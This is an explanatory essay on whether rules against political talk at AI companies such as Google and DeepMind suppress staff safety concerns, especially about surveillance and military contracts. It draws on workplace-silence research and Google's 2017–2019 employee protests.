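# Norms against politics at AI companies and the safety concerns their staff raise

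## What a norm against politics is and how it could filter safety concerns

Many technology companies, including some that build artificial intelligence (AI), ask their employees to keep politics out of work, either through written rules or through habit. This practice affects AI safety because employees are often the first to notice that a system is dangerous or that a customer may misuse it, and some of these concerns involve governments, police and wars. For example, an engineer might learn that a government customer could use the company's model to search the messages and movements of millions of people who aren't suspected of anything. The engineer thinks this is mass surveillance and that the company should refuse to help. Saying so at work could be seen as raising a safety concern or as talking about politics.

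In February 2026, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, emailed three chief executives within Google and asked them to stop supplying the US immigration authorities. In the email, reprinted in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he wrote, "My concern is not about politics", which suggests he suspected that some readers would think it was.

### The forms the norm takes

An apolitical norm calls for staff to keep political subjects out of work. It takes three forms, which often occur together: a written rule, moderation of internal forums, and an unwritten expectation.

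A well-known written rule comes from outside AI. In September 2020 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, announced in a public post that staff would no longer discuss causes or candidates at work "when unrelated to our mission". He made exceptions for whistleblowing and for discussing pay and conditions, violations of law and disagreements about the work itself. Google had issued similar guidelines a year earlier. *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates* (Morris, 2019) quotes them as discouraging "a raging debate over politics or the latest news story" but leaving staff "free to raise concerns and respectfully question and debate the company's activities".

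On paper, the engineer may speak, since what a customer does with the model is plainly the company's business. But the line between company business and politics can be unclear. In September 2024 Google tightened the rules for Memegen, an internal board where staff post captioned pictures. CNBC, in *Google curbs politics discussion among employees on U.S. Election Day* (2024), quoted a document that bans "geopolitical content" and gives as examples "military conflicts, economic actions, territorial disputes, and other international affairs unrelated to Google". The words "unrelated to Google" could qualify the whole list or only its final item, and an employee deciding whether to post has no way to tell which. Under the second reading, a post about a war breaks the rule even when one of the armies is a Google customer.

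Moderators settle such doubts case by case, so moderation should count as a form of the norm in its own right. Google announced a tool for flagging posts and a team of moderators along with its 2019 guidelines, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Doesn't Want Staff Debating Politics at Work Anymore* (2019). Within months, employees told reporters that moderators had deleted at least two memes about Google's decision to hire a man whom staff criticised for his work at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Although the appointment was a company matter, Google also reportedly removed questions about it from the site where staff vote on what to ask management, according to Business Standard's *Some employees chafe as Google's new internal rules take hold*.

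Unwritten expectations leave the least evidence. Turner understood that Google "frowned upon" staff who organised directly through large internal channels, so Turner noted who had reacted with a heart to a post about military contracts and wrote to them privately. Leaders can also signal an expectation through the timing of a statement. In April 2024, a day after Google fired 28 workers over a sit-in against its cloud contract with Israel, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the office was not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Fortune (2024) noted that Pichai did not specifically mention the protests.

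### Four stages at which a concern can be lost

Researchers who study workplaces distinguish between voice and silence. Voice means raising a problem or suggesting a better way of doing things to someone at work who could act on it. Silence means withholding a concern that one could raise. Morrison (2014) stresses in *Employee Voice and Silence* that a person with nothing to say is not silent in this sense. Voice does not include going to the press or a regulator, and Morrison's 2022 review of the field leaves such whistleblowing out.

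Before the engineer's worry can change anything, the engineer has to see it as a work matter, decide to raise it, find a channel that accepts it, and get a substantive answer. A norm against politics could stop the worry at each of these stages in a different way.

A vague rule would do most harm when the engineer is deciding whether the worry is a work matter. The engineer may class surveillance as a private opinion, like a view on taxes. An opinion piece in CoinDesk cited reporting by Wired that Armstrong's memo had left Coinbase staff unsure which topics were off limits, and predicted that people would "err on the side of excessive caution". This is a critic's prediction, not a measurement, but it fits a point in Axios' *Crypto firm's "no politics" experiment* (2020) that avoiding politics requires someone to define it, and at Coinbase that would be Armstrong. The same article listed military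 contracts and work for authoritarian governments among the "politically charged issues" that tech workers were raising, so the journalists too had classed questions about a company's own products as political. A loss at this stage is also the hardest to detect, because an engineer who has concluded that surveillance is not a workplace matter is not knowingly withholding anything, and could truthfully say in a survey that there was no work concern to report.

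Suppose the engineer does see the concern as a work matter. Raising it still risks looking like an activist, and the engineer can reduce that risk by changing the framing, meaning the terms in which a person puts a concern: moral, legal, technical or commercial. Turner's email warned of human rights abuses and, in the same sentence, of "reputational risk to any vendors involved". DeepMind staff who wrote a letter against military contracts in 2024 said their concerns were not "about the geopolitics of any particular conflict", although The Verge reported that the letter linked to an article on Google's contract with the Israeli military. Such disclaimers are decent evidence that the writers felt a norm, but not that the norm silences anyone, because these people spoke up. There is some reason to expect the norm to discourage warnings more than suggestions. Morrison notes that psychological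 safety, a team's shared belief that members can speak up without punishment or lasting blame, is more closely linked to raising problems than to making suggestions.

Then the engineer needs somewhere to take the concern. An internal forum is quick, but moderators watch it. A reporting channel is an official route, such as a hotline, a committee or a regulator. It typically exists for particular kinds of trouble, such as a breach of law or company policy, or a dangerous capability listed in the lab's safety framework. The framework is a published document that sets out what the lab tests for and how it will respond. Government surveillance may fit none of these categories. In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful use" terms, which let a government customer use a model for anything legal. *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, an article in Transformer,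 quotes Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, as saying of the deal that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting "can both be lawful under some circumstances". An engineer who objects to a lawful use has no violation to report, which leaves a manager or the forum, where the norm against politics applies.

The norm can also filter a concern at the last stage, when management answers it. A manager who replies that the company does not do politics has responded to the concern's political label without addressing whether the customer can do this with the model or whether the contract forbids it. Executives can also say nothing, as the three who received Turner's email did, though this is weak evidence of a filter because executives ignore a lot of mail. Turner later wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight rules, which is about as unpolitical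 a form as such a concern can take. DeepMind's chief executive referred it to policy staff, but Turner never received their evaluation, and a political tone was probably not the main reason.

### Which concerns look political

Two broad categories recur among the concerns of people at AI companies. A catastrophic-risk concern is a worry about mass harm from an AI system, such as weapons of mass destruction or loss of human control. A misuse concern is a worry that people, companies or governments will use an AI system to do harm, at any scale. The categories overlap because the first is defined by the size of the harm and the second by who does it. A terrorist who builds a biological weapon with a model's help misuses the model and may cause a catastrophe. A model that escapes its developers' control could cause one without anyone misusing it. A police force that uses AI to track protesters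 misuses it without causing mass casualties, though surveillance of a whole population is harder to classify.

Commentators nonetheless often present the categories as opposed. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) presented her decision as a response to current military contracts and contrasted it with "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse".

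If a norm against politics filters concerns, it would probably filter those about governments more than those about bioweapons, which no one at the company and no political party supports. Elected politicians run the agency, so an employee who accuses it also accuses them, in front of colleagues who voted for them. Naming a conflict divides staff before anyone mentions a product, and Google's 2024 rule for Memegen lists military conflicts by name. A bioweapon concern usually leads to a test or a filter, whereas a surveillance concern may end in a demand that the company turn down a paying customer. The surveillance concern is no less factual for this. Whether a model can profile a million people from bulk data is a technical question, and an engineer may be the best person to answer it.

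Whether a concern counts as dissent depends partly on the employer's position. By May 2026 Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted the Pentagon's terms or similar ones, and Anthropic was the only AI lab that had refused, according to Fortune (2026). An engineer who opposed using AI for mass surveillance was therefore repeating company policy at Anthropic but contradicting a signed contract at Google. The subject alone therefore doesn't determine whether colleagues hear a concern as politics, and the employer's position is a likely factor.

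### Other reasons for silence

Staff may stay silent about surveillance for reasons unrelated to any norm against politics. The main ones are confidentiality, fear of retaliation and a sense that speaking up is futile, and all three are easy to find at the same companies.

Confidentiality agreements limit what employees may tell outsiders. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration among DeepMind staff in London at legally binding limits on their speech, and *'Nice face of the devil'* (Breese, 2026) reports that Liguori's resignation led Google to reverse course on silencing former employees. Such agreements should keep employees quiet in public whatever the topic, but not among colleagues. Employees would talk freely to each other about surveillance, and would be as quiet in public about a failed safety test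 as about a war. An apolitical norm should have nearly the opposite effect, making employees quieter inside the company about some subjects than others.

Retaliation means punishing an employee for raising a concern. *Google is censoring anti-ICE speech in the workplace*, an article in the newsletter Blood in the Machine, quotes an organiser of a 2026 petition against Google's work for the immigration authorities, who said that "the expectation of retaliation is very widespread" and that many colleagues hesitated to sign. Employees fear retaliation for anything that angers management, political or not, so this fear should also quiet an engineer who wants to delay a profitable launch for more testing. An anonymous channel should bring out many of the concerns that employees withhold from fear, but fewer of those they withhold because they think the subject does not belong at work.

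These two causes are hard to separate once a company enforces its norm. Google told staff in 2024 that they would lose access to Memegen after three violations, and an employee who keeps quiet after two is both following a rule and avoiding a penalty. The useful evidence is how moderators treat posts on each side of an issue. If they remove posts that praise a military contract as readily as posts that attack it, they are enforcing a rule about topics, but if they remove only the attacks, they are using the word "political" to cover for retaliation.

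Futility is the belief that speaking will not help. Turner decided against a petition over immigration enforcement partly because Google had already ignored a large one. Silence of this kind should depend on how the company has responded to past concerns, whatever their subject, so a visible success should reduce it even if the rules on political talk don't change.

The most informative comparison would be of concerns that involve the same harm but differ in how political they are. For example, staff might learn that a model helps a private firm track people without their consent, or that it helps a government agency do the same. If they report the firm but not the agency, and the confidentiality terms, the fear of punishment and the hope of an answer are the same in both cases, the norm is the most likely explanation. A company could also compare how many concerns of each kind staff raised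 before and after it adopted a rule against politics.

### The case that the norm helps

One can reasonably argue that a norm against politics has the opposite effect. Armstrong said that most employees want work to be "a refuge from the division that is increasingly present in the world", and that activism unrelated to a company's mission distracts and divides its staff. Google gave similar reasons. According to HR Dive, a spokeswoman attributed the 2019 guidelines to "a year of increased incivility on our internal platforms" and said that staff had asked for clearer rules. *Googlers poke fun at a policy against making election memes* (Langley, 2024) reports that a spokesperson told Business Insider that staff found political topics distracting.

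Applied to safety, the argument is roughly that a warning persuades colleagues only if they trust the motive behind it. If employees have spent the year fighting over elections and wars, they may see a warning about a model as part of the fight, and half the company may discount a safety team that has taken a side. Without those fights, an engineer can report a dangerous test result to a manager who supports the other party and expect to be heard. Even the surveillance concern might persuade more people if the engineer had to describe what the system does without mentioning who runs the agency.

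The evidence for this is thin so far. Armstrong and Google's spokespeople were defending their own policies, and they talked about civility, distraction and productivity, not how many safety concerns staff raised. SIOP, a professional society for workplace psychologists, cites research in which employees spoke up less when they saw their organisation as "highly political". But the phrase there appears to mean office politics, the manoeuvring for favour and advancement, so the finding is at most an analogy.

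Both hypotheses could also be true of the same rule. A calmer workplace might lead staff to report more concerns about bioweapons and escaping models, while the engineer worried about surveillance decides to say nothing. The company would then see the total number of concerns rise and conclude that its staff were speaking up, so any count has to separate the concerns by kind.

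## What research on workplace silence has found

Since at least the 1960s, researchers have studied what people keep to themselves at work, and why. Most of the studies concern matters such as drug errors, incompetent bosses and clumsy procedures, and they contain little about politics. They are still relevant to an engineer who fears that a government customer will use a model for mass surveillance, because they show how people come to treat a subject as unfit to discuss at work and how little a manager can learn from the concerns staff do raise.

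In *The Moral Muteness of Managers*, Bird and Waters (1989) described a widespread reluctance among managers to discuss moral issues in moral terms, even when they were acting for moral reasons. They found that many business people thought moral talk could disturb harmony at work, make managers less effective and weaken their image of power. Coinbase and Google later gave similar reasons, division and distraction, for limiting political talk. But these managers kept quiet without a rule requiring it, so a company that dropped its norm against politics might find that staff still avoided calling a contract wrong. They also warned of "amnesia about ethical dimensions of business practice", which would leave an engineer no longer seeing surveillance as an ethical problem at work.

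### Why few reports can mean few problems or much silence

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, expected better-run hospital units to make fewer drug errors, but *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reported the opposite. The study covered eight units chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports from staff. The rate of errors that had harmed a patient or could have done so ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit.

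Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher error rates. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. Edmondson's explanation was that staff in these units were more willing to report mistakes. A second researcher, who knew neither the error counts nor the survey answers, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and this ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit. Coaching ratings showed no link with harmful drug reactions that involved no human error, which staff had no reason to hide. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the charts, a correlation too weak to be statistically significant.

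The study is well reasoned, but it covered only eight units, and the survey's measure of willingness to report errors fell short of statistical significance. Edmondson accepted that the data could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so a unit with a high count might have reported more errors, made more, or both.

Later hospital research is mixed. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, a systematic review, found six studies of medication errors, four of which linked better attitudes to safety with fewer errors. Several of those results relied on nurses' own accounts of how often errors happened, which could have the same problem. *Relationships between nurse managers' work activities, nurses' job satisfaction, patient satisfaction* found that two hospitals had roughly 10 and 15 times as many medication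 errors as a third. Differences in the quality of care alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Similarly, if an AI company receives no complaints about surveillance for a year, it may be that no customer is doing it, or that everyone who suspects it has kept quiet. In the hospitals, investigators could compare staff reports with the charts. A company would need another source like this, such as auditors who check how customers use its models without waiting for an employee to complain.

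### Psychological safety inside a team

Edmondson later designed a survey to measure psychological safety and gave it to 427 members of 51 teams at an office-furniture maker with about 5,000 employees (*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, 1999). Team members rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". Teams that scored higher also did more to learn from their work, for example by seeking feedback and talking about errors. The correlation was 0.80 when members rated their own team's behaviour and 0.60 when outsiders who received the team's work rated it. The lower figure is the better guide, because different people rated safety and behaviour.

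Edmondson surveyed one company at one time, so the results cannot show that psychological safety causes learning. Other researchers have found similar links elsewhere. *A study of error reporting by nurses* (Munn, Lynn and Knafl, 2023) surveyed more than 650 nurses and nurse managers and found that psychological safety and inclusive leaders were important to speaking up. *Weaponizing the Appraisal* cites Frazier and colleagues' 2017 meta-analysis of 136 studies as confirming that psychological safety robustly predicts organisational outcomes.

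However, the survey asked about mistakes, help and respect within a team. A team could score well on all of these while its members still believed that they shouldn't discuss a government contract in a meeting. An AI company would therefore learn little from a high score about whether its norm against politics was silencing people.

Edmondson also distinguished psychological safety from cohesion, and cited research in which close-knit groups became less willing to disagree. This is a problem for the argument that apolitical norms help by making a workplace more harmonious. Brian Armstrong wanted Coinbase to be a refuge from division, but staff can get along better and still be reluctant to raise concerns.

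### What employees withhold and why

*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) proposed a theory of how silence can spread well beyond a team. In this theory, managers who see criticism as a threat, or who assume that employees mainly look after themselves, leave few openings for objections. Employees watch what happens to colleagues, talk it over and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, a popular account of the theory, cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

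Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 part-time MBA students at one university who worked full-time in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. Thirty-four of them (85 per cent) could recall an issue that they thought important and had felt unable to raise with a boss. The sample is too small and too particular to give a rate for workers in general, but it does show that silence is ordinary among educated professionals, a group that includes most AI researchers.

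The most common reason for staying silent was fear of a negative label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", which 30 per cent mentioned. Another 27.5 per cent mentioned fear of damaging a relationship, 25 per cent a sense that speaking up would be futile, 22.5 per cent fear of retaliation, and 20 per cent worry about hurting someone else. These figures are too close together, in a sample of 40, to rank the reasons with confidence. They do suggest that an engineer could have reason to keep quiet at a company that has never punished anyone for speaking.

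"Activist" could work as a label the way "troublemaker" does, although the interviewers did not ask about politics. Milliken and colleagues speculated that once a label sticks, coworkers interpret whatever the person does in light of it, so that even a plain question in a meeting looks like an attempt to cause trouble. The person would lose credibility, then cooperation, and find the job harder to do. If that is right, an engineer known for objecting to surveillance may find coworkers less receptive to a later warning about bioweapons. A prudent engineer might therefore protect their credibility by raising only concerns that nobody disputes.

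About a quarter of interviewees said they could speak only to certain people or about certain issues. Most of these could raise problems with a specific task or project, but not wider concerns about the organisation. At an AI lab, a failed safety test would usually count as a problem with a project, and a contract with the immigration authorities as a concern about the organisation.

The most common topic was the competence of a colleague or boss, which 37.5 per cent of people mentioned, while 22.5 per cent mentioned disagreement with company policies or decisions and 20 per cent mentioned ethics or fairness. These figures don't measure what proportion of each kind of concern went unspoken. Ethical concerns could be rarer than complaints about colleagues and still be the most likely to be withheld.

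Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. A manager therefore can't assume that someone will speak up just because many people know.

### Rules that nobody states

An employee can also keep quiet without feeling afraid. For *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), Detert and Edmondson interviewed people at a large corporation and found them reluctant to offer even suggestions that would help the company. They traced this to unexamined beliefs, such as that nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution, and that whoever designed a process will take offence at criticism of it. People also believed that speaking up damages a career, and that they should not make a boss look bad in front of a group or raise problems in front of the boss's superiors. In later surveys, these beliefs helped predict silence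 even after the researchers accounted for other known causes.

Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes a passage from the paper in which "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". An apolitical norm would be expected to have much the same effect. The belief that "politics doesn't belong at work" has the same form as the beliefs Detert and Edmondson measured, though it wasn't one of them. An employee who held it might stay silent about surveillance without any threat from management.

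The belief that people need solid data before speaking up could favour some safety concerns even if nobody at the company cared about politics. A researcher worried about bioweapons can often bring a test result to a meeting, but an engineer worried about surveillance may have only a contract clause and a suspicion about what the customer plans to do. If the engineer stayed silent for lack of data, the silence would look like the effect of an apolitical norm.

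Detert and Edmondson thought that people learn these beliefs early, from parents, teachers and coaches. Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, argued that people also learn them at work. They studied 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations and found that people in the same team or organisation tended to share the same beliefs. These shared beliefs helped explain people's motives for silence, even after accounting for managers' openness and the general climate.

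In their theory, a group begins by openly discussing what its members can safely say and stops once everyone takes the answer for granted. Their data could not test this sequence, because that would require following the same groups over time. If the theory is right, a company that repealed a written rule against politics would not immediately get its staff talking again, because employees would first need to see someone speak and come to no harm.

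### Moral and business language

Employees who do speak up about an issue often change how they describe it first. Sonenshein (2006), in *Crafting social issues at work*, tested this in an experiment with MBA students, described in Conner (2007), *From the Bottom Line of Our Hearts*. Each student chose a social issue that mattered to them and gave their private reasons for caring about it. Half then read about a company that embraced corporate social responsibility, and half about a company that shunned it. Each student then wrote a memo to a boss, a peer or a subordinate at the company, trying to make that person care about the issue.

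The students' memos contained more economic reasons and fewer moral ones than their private statements. The shift was larger when students wrote to a boss or to the company that shunned social responsibility. Rice Business' *How Employees Shape The Companies That Help Reshape Society* gives the example of a human resources manager who wants to recruit a diverse workforce to redress past discrimination but tells superiors it would bring in more customers.

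Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to testing an apolitical norm, since students adjusted their arguments after learning what the company cared about. Because every student had to write a memo, however, the experiment shows how a company's attitude changes the wording of a concern, but not how many people would have written nothing given the choice.

Sonenshein admired people who could adapt their arguments, but acknowledged that an organisation might then not recognise the true reasons for its actions. This could be a serious problem when the concern is about safety, because the framing affects what counts as a solution. In his email to Google executives, Alex Turner mentioned both human rights abuses and reputational risk. If an engineer mentions only the risk to the company's reputation, managers can address it by keeping the contract out of the news while the surveillance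 continues.

Business language may also persuade less well than employees expect. In *The money or the morals*, Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) ran three field surveys and an experiment based on a written scenario. They found that moral language influenced managers most, especially when employees tied it to the organisation's values or mission. In slides on an earlier version of the work, Mayer (2016) reported no effect for the business case. According to the published study, moral language worked because managers expected to feel guilty if they didn't act. The study found no support for the explanation that moral language inspired them to do good.

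The field surveys call for caution because employees chose their own arguments, and those who spoke in moral terms may have had managers who already sympathised. The experiment partly addresses this problem, but it used a scenario on paper, with no actual revenue at stake.

If the result holds at AI companies, a norm against politics could lead employees to give up their most persuasive argument. The loss would probably be greater for some concerns than others. Rice Business summarises the practical advice as echoing the company's professed values. At a lab whose stated mission is to make AI safe, a warning about bioweapons easily does this, but a warning about surveillance does so easily only if the company has also committed to privacy or civil rights. Otherwise the employee must first argue that the mission covers surveillance, and only then that the contract violates the mission. A manager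 can end the conversation at the first step by calling the subject political.

### An invented example of how losses add up

An example with invented numbers shows how moderate losses at several stages can badly distort what a manager sees. Suppose that in one year a lab's staff come across 100 problems involving bioweapons and 100 involving government surveillance, all equally serious. The table shows how many remain after each of the first three stages at which a concern can be lost, with the share that passes that stage in brackets.

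| Stage | Bioweapon concerns | Surveillance concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Staff come across the problem | 100 | 100 |
| They see it as a work matter | 90 (0.9) | 50 (0.5) |
| They decide to raise it | 54 (0.6) | 20 (0.4) |
| A channel accepts it | 43 (0.8) | 10 (0.5) |

Bioweapon and surveillance problems are equally common, but a manager who sees only the 43 and the 10 would conclude that bioweapon problems are about four times as common, and might assign staff and money accordingly. No single stage looks especially unfair, since even the widest gap, 0.9 against 0.5, is less than double. The overall difference is large because the losses multiply across stages.

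Suppose the manager suspects silence and runs an anonymous survey asking employees whether they have withheld any concern about work. Employees knowingly withheld 36 bioweapon concerns (90 minus 54) and 30 surveillance concerns (50 minus 20), so they would appear slightly more afraid to speak about bioweapons. That result would be misleading, because the survey would miss the 50 surveillance problems that employees never regarded as work matters. A better survey would describe specific situations, ask whether employees had come across them, and then ask what they did.

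Fixing one stage would help less than the manager might hope. If the lab opened a channel that accepted surveillance concerns as readily as bioweapon concerns, the manager would receive 16 surveillance concerns instead of 10. The manager might conclude from the increase that surveillance was getting worse, just as a hospital administrator could have mistaken openness about errors in Edmondson's best-led units for carelessness.

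No one could detect the mistake from the reports alone, because a lab with exactly 43 bioweapon problems, 10 surveillance problems and a staff who reported every one would produce the same two numbers.

### How far the findings carry over to AI labs

Interviews with AI staff are more direct evidence about AI labs than studies of nurses or accountants, but the general research gives some idea of what to expect. It includes a two-year study at Google, which found that feeling secure enough to contribute was by far the most common feature of the company's high-performing teams, according to The New York Times.

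The hospital findings should apply best to concerns that resemble a drug error. Everyone on a ward agrees that patients should get the right drug, so a nurse who reports a mistake risks blame but is unlikely to start an argument about values. The same is largely true of a researcher who finds that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen. An engineer who objects to a surveillance contract is more likely to start such an argument, because some colleagues may think the contract is right. A supportive manager can promise not to punish either employee, but can't promise the engineer that colleagues will agree there is a problem.

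The engineer is also challenging an executive decision, so the situation is closer to those in the interviews by Milliken and colleagues than to the hospital study. People in those interviews withheld disagreements with company policy as well as news of mistakes. The research on framing is also relevant because it concerns employees who want their employer to change course on a social issue.

Differences in power could make staff at AI labs more candid than staff at ordinary firms, at least near the top. Rice Business, reporting on Sonenshein's work, says that the more power employees have, the more closely the way they talk about an issue matches what they believe about it. A senior researcher whom the company wants to keep may say plainly that a contract is wrong, while a new colleague may call it a reputational risk or say nothing. Outsiders who judged the lab by its best-known dissenters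 would then underestimate how quiet everyone else was.

Silence about surveillance may also be harder to detect than silence about drug errors. A hospital can check its charts for drug errors, and an AI lab can test whether its model helps with bioweapons, even if no employee raises the matter. But the lab may have no comparable record of what a government agency does with the model after signing the contract. The concerns that a norm against politics is most likely to suppress could therefore also be the ones a company is least able to discover in other ways.

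More than a quarter of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed feared damaging a relationship by speaking up. Political quarrels could add to that fear, so the finding fits the argument that a norm against politics helps people speak up. But none of these studies compared workplaces with and without a ban on political talk.

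## Google's protests and its rules on political debate, 2017 to 2019

Google let staff argue about almost anything at work until June 2018, when it wrote rules against some kinds of argument. It wrote stricter rules in August 2019. In the months before the first rules, employees campaigned successfully against a military use of AI. This history allows only a rough before-and-after comparison, because Google also changed its policies on secrecy, meetings and access to documents in the same two years.

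### What the open forums allowed

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wanted employees to question authority. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), which drew on interviews with 32 current and former employees, described tens of thousands of internal mailing lists and message boards, on subjects from engineering to cats. At TGIF, the weekly all-staff meeting, anyone could question senior managers. Paul Buchheit, the engineer credited with the motto "Don't be evil", told Kowitt that any employee could ask whether a project lived up to it. An engineer worried about a customer could therefore raise the concern without first deciding whether it was political. The main taboo was talking to the press without approval.

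Employees could still get into trouble for what they posted. An advice memo written for the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to act together, describes a dispute from 2015 (Kearney, 2016, *Google, Inc*). An engineer believed that colleagues who criticised Google's diversity programmes were publicly denounced and faced calls for their dismissal. Google also let staff send comments about a colleague to that colleague's manager, who could use them in an appraisal, so an argument on a message board could lead to a bad review.

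When a senior vice president posted an appeal for civility, the engineer asked whether Google could add "a clear statement of banned opinions" to the employee handbook. The vice president answered, "don't do what you're doing here", and Google gave the engineer a final written warning. Google had no written ban on any subject, and management would not spell out the limit the engineer had crossed. Kearney concluded that the warning was unlawful because the engineer had been raising a group's concerns about working conditions. The memo does not name the engineer, but its facts match the account of Kevin Cernekee in Bloomberg Law's *Google Workers Free to Talk Pay, Diversity Under NLRB Settlement* (2019).

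### The Damore memo

James Damore, another engineer, set off a much larger quarrel in the summer of 2017. After a company event on diversity, he wrote a memo criticising Google's diversity programmes and posted it on 2 July in an internal group for discussing them. He spent a month revising it with colleagues' suggestions, then posted it to a bigger group. Damore argued that Google had a left-leaning "monoculture" in which people shamed dissenters into silence, and that biological differences between men and women probably explained part of the gender gap in technology.

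Many employees complained about Damore's memo, according to a legal memo that the National Labor Relations Board (2018) later released. At least two women withdrew from consideration for engineering jobs and gave Damore's memo as the reason. One colleague wrote to Damore, "I will keep hounding you until one of us is fired", and received a final warning. Google fired Damore on 7 August.

Damore took his case to the labor board, where a lawyer concluded that the law probably protected his memo's criticism of Google's programmes. The lawyer found that its statements about women's "neuroticism" and men's IQ were not protected, because they were discriminatory and amounted to sexual harassment, and that Google had dismissed him only for those statements. Damore's director had read him a prepared text that included the line "Having a different political view is absolutely fine." The lawyer advised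 the board to dismiss the charge, but Damore withdrew it in January 2018, as the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported, so the board never ruled.

The affair gave people on each side a reason to stop posting. Damore said that colleagues who were afraid to speak publicly had thanked him privately. His sympathisers leaked message-board comments by supporters of diversity programmes, including the engineer Liz Fong-Jones, to right-wing news sites. Fong-Jones told Kowitt that harassment and violent threats followed. Google cancelled a company-wide meeting about the memo after employees' questions and names appeared online. These events are good evidence that open political argument can frighten people, but nobody counted how many stopped posting, and Damore had an interest in claiming secret support.

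The Damore case is weak evidence that a ban on politics would have helped. Damore was commenting on company programmes in a group that existed for that purpose, and most apolitical norms allow comment on company business. Google was also able to fire him under its existing harassment policy. The leaks had more effect on later protests. Fong-Jones had always kept her criticism of Google inside the company, but after managers failed to stop the harassment, she and 14 other current and former employees spoke to Wired in January 2018.

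### The campaign against Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google became a subcontractor in 2017, and several senior engineers objected internally. Most staff learned of the contract only in early 2018, when an employee wrote an unsanctioned post about it on the internal social network. Executives replied that the work was defensive, but some employees still worried about misuse, fearing that it would make drone strikes more lethal and lead to further military deals.

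The protesters' letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, quoted in Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*, began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked Pichai to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy against building warfare technology. In early April, Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that more than 3,100 people had signed, including dozens of senior engineers. The total eventually reached nearly 5,000.

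9to5Google put Google's workforce at 80,000 that year, so about 6 per cent signed. The count does not show whether the rest disagreed, did not care, never saw the letter or kept quiet. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war*, a company spokesman said most people had signed before Google had a chance to explain the project.

Google then tried to explain the contract. Diane Greene, head of its cloud business, defended it at a company-wide meeting, and management held three town halls on the ethics of AI. At a TGIF in March, an employee who had left the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology asked how she could let management know that this was not okay. Brin told her that being able to ask the question there was a powerful voice. But she could already speak and wanted a way to affect the decision.

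The organisers made sure someone asked about Maven at TGIF every week. They handed out stickers, posted mocking memes and kept count of the people who quit. A few employees refused to interview job candidates. In April someone leaked the letter to The New York Times, and in May about a dozen employees resigned, according to Gizmodo. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have supported later stages of Maven, also left over the project.

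In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. It promised not to build AI weapons and set limits on surveillance work, but it removed these commitments in 2025. *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (Casilli, 2018), by one of the outside academics who had supported the protest, pointed out that Google had not given up military work altogether. Most of the activists counted the announcement as a win. Pichai played down their influence, saying "We don't run the company by referendum" and that he had listened to people who actually worked on AI, some of whom may well have signed the letter.

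It is hard to say how much the forums contributed to the win, because by June Google also faced bad press and resignations. But the senior engineers' earlier objections had not ended the contract, and the petition could hardly have grown so large if staff had been unable to learn about Maven and recruit each other on the company's network.

The protesters also felt free to make an openly moral argument. When DeepMind staff wrote a letter against military contracts in 2024, under stricter rules, they were careful to say they had no geopolitical motive. A stronger norm against politics could explain their caution, although the two letters had different authors and concerned different contracts.

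### Dragonfly and the walkout

In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that would have blocked information on subjects such as human rights and democracy. Most employees had not heard of it, and some who were indirectly involved had not known what they were working on. Employees disagreed about the project, and some supported a return to China. Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, resigned and wrote to a US Senate committee asking for more oversight of the industry. By the end of the year Google had told all the Dragonfly staff that it was moving them to other work, and it later said it had no plans to launch search in China.

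Poulson told Kowitt that the company had said he might one day return. It could ignore his politics and focus on his technical work, as long as he did nothing unforgivable, such as speaking to the press. If that is accurate, leaks bothered Google more than political opinions did. Leaks had also damaged TGIF. At a meeting that August, someone leaked Brin and Pichai's remarks to a New York Times reporter, who tweeted them live. Colin McMillen, an engineer at the time, thought that executives would never again say anything interesting at TGIF.

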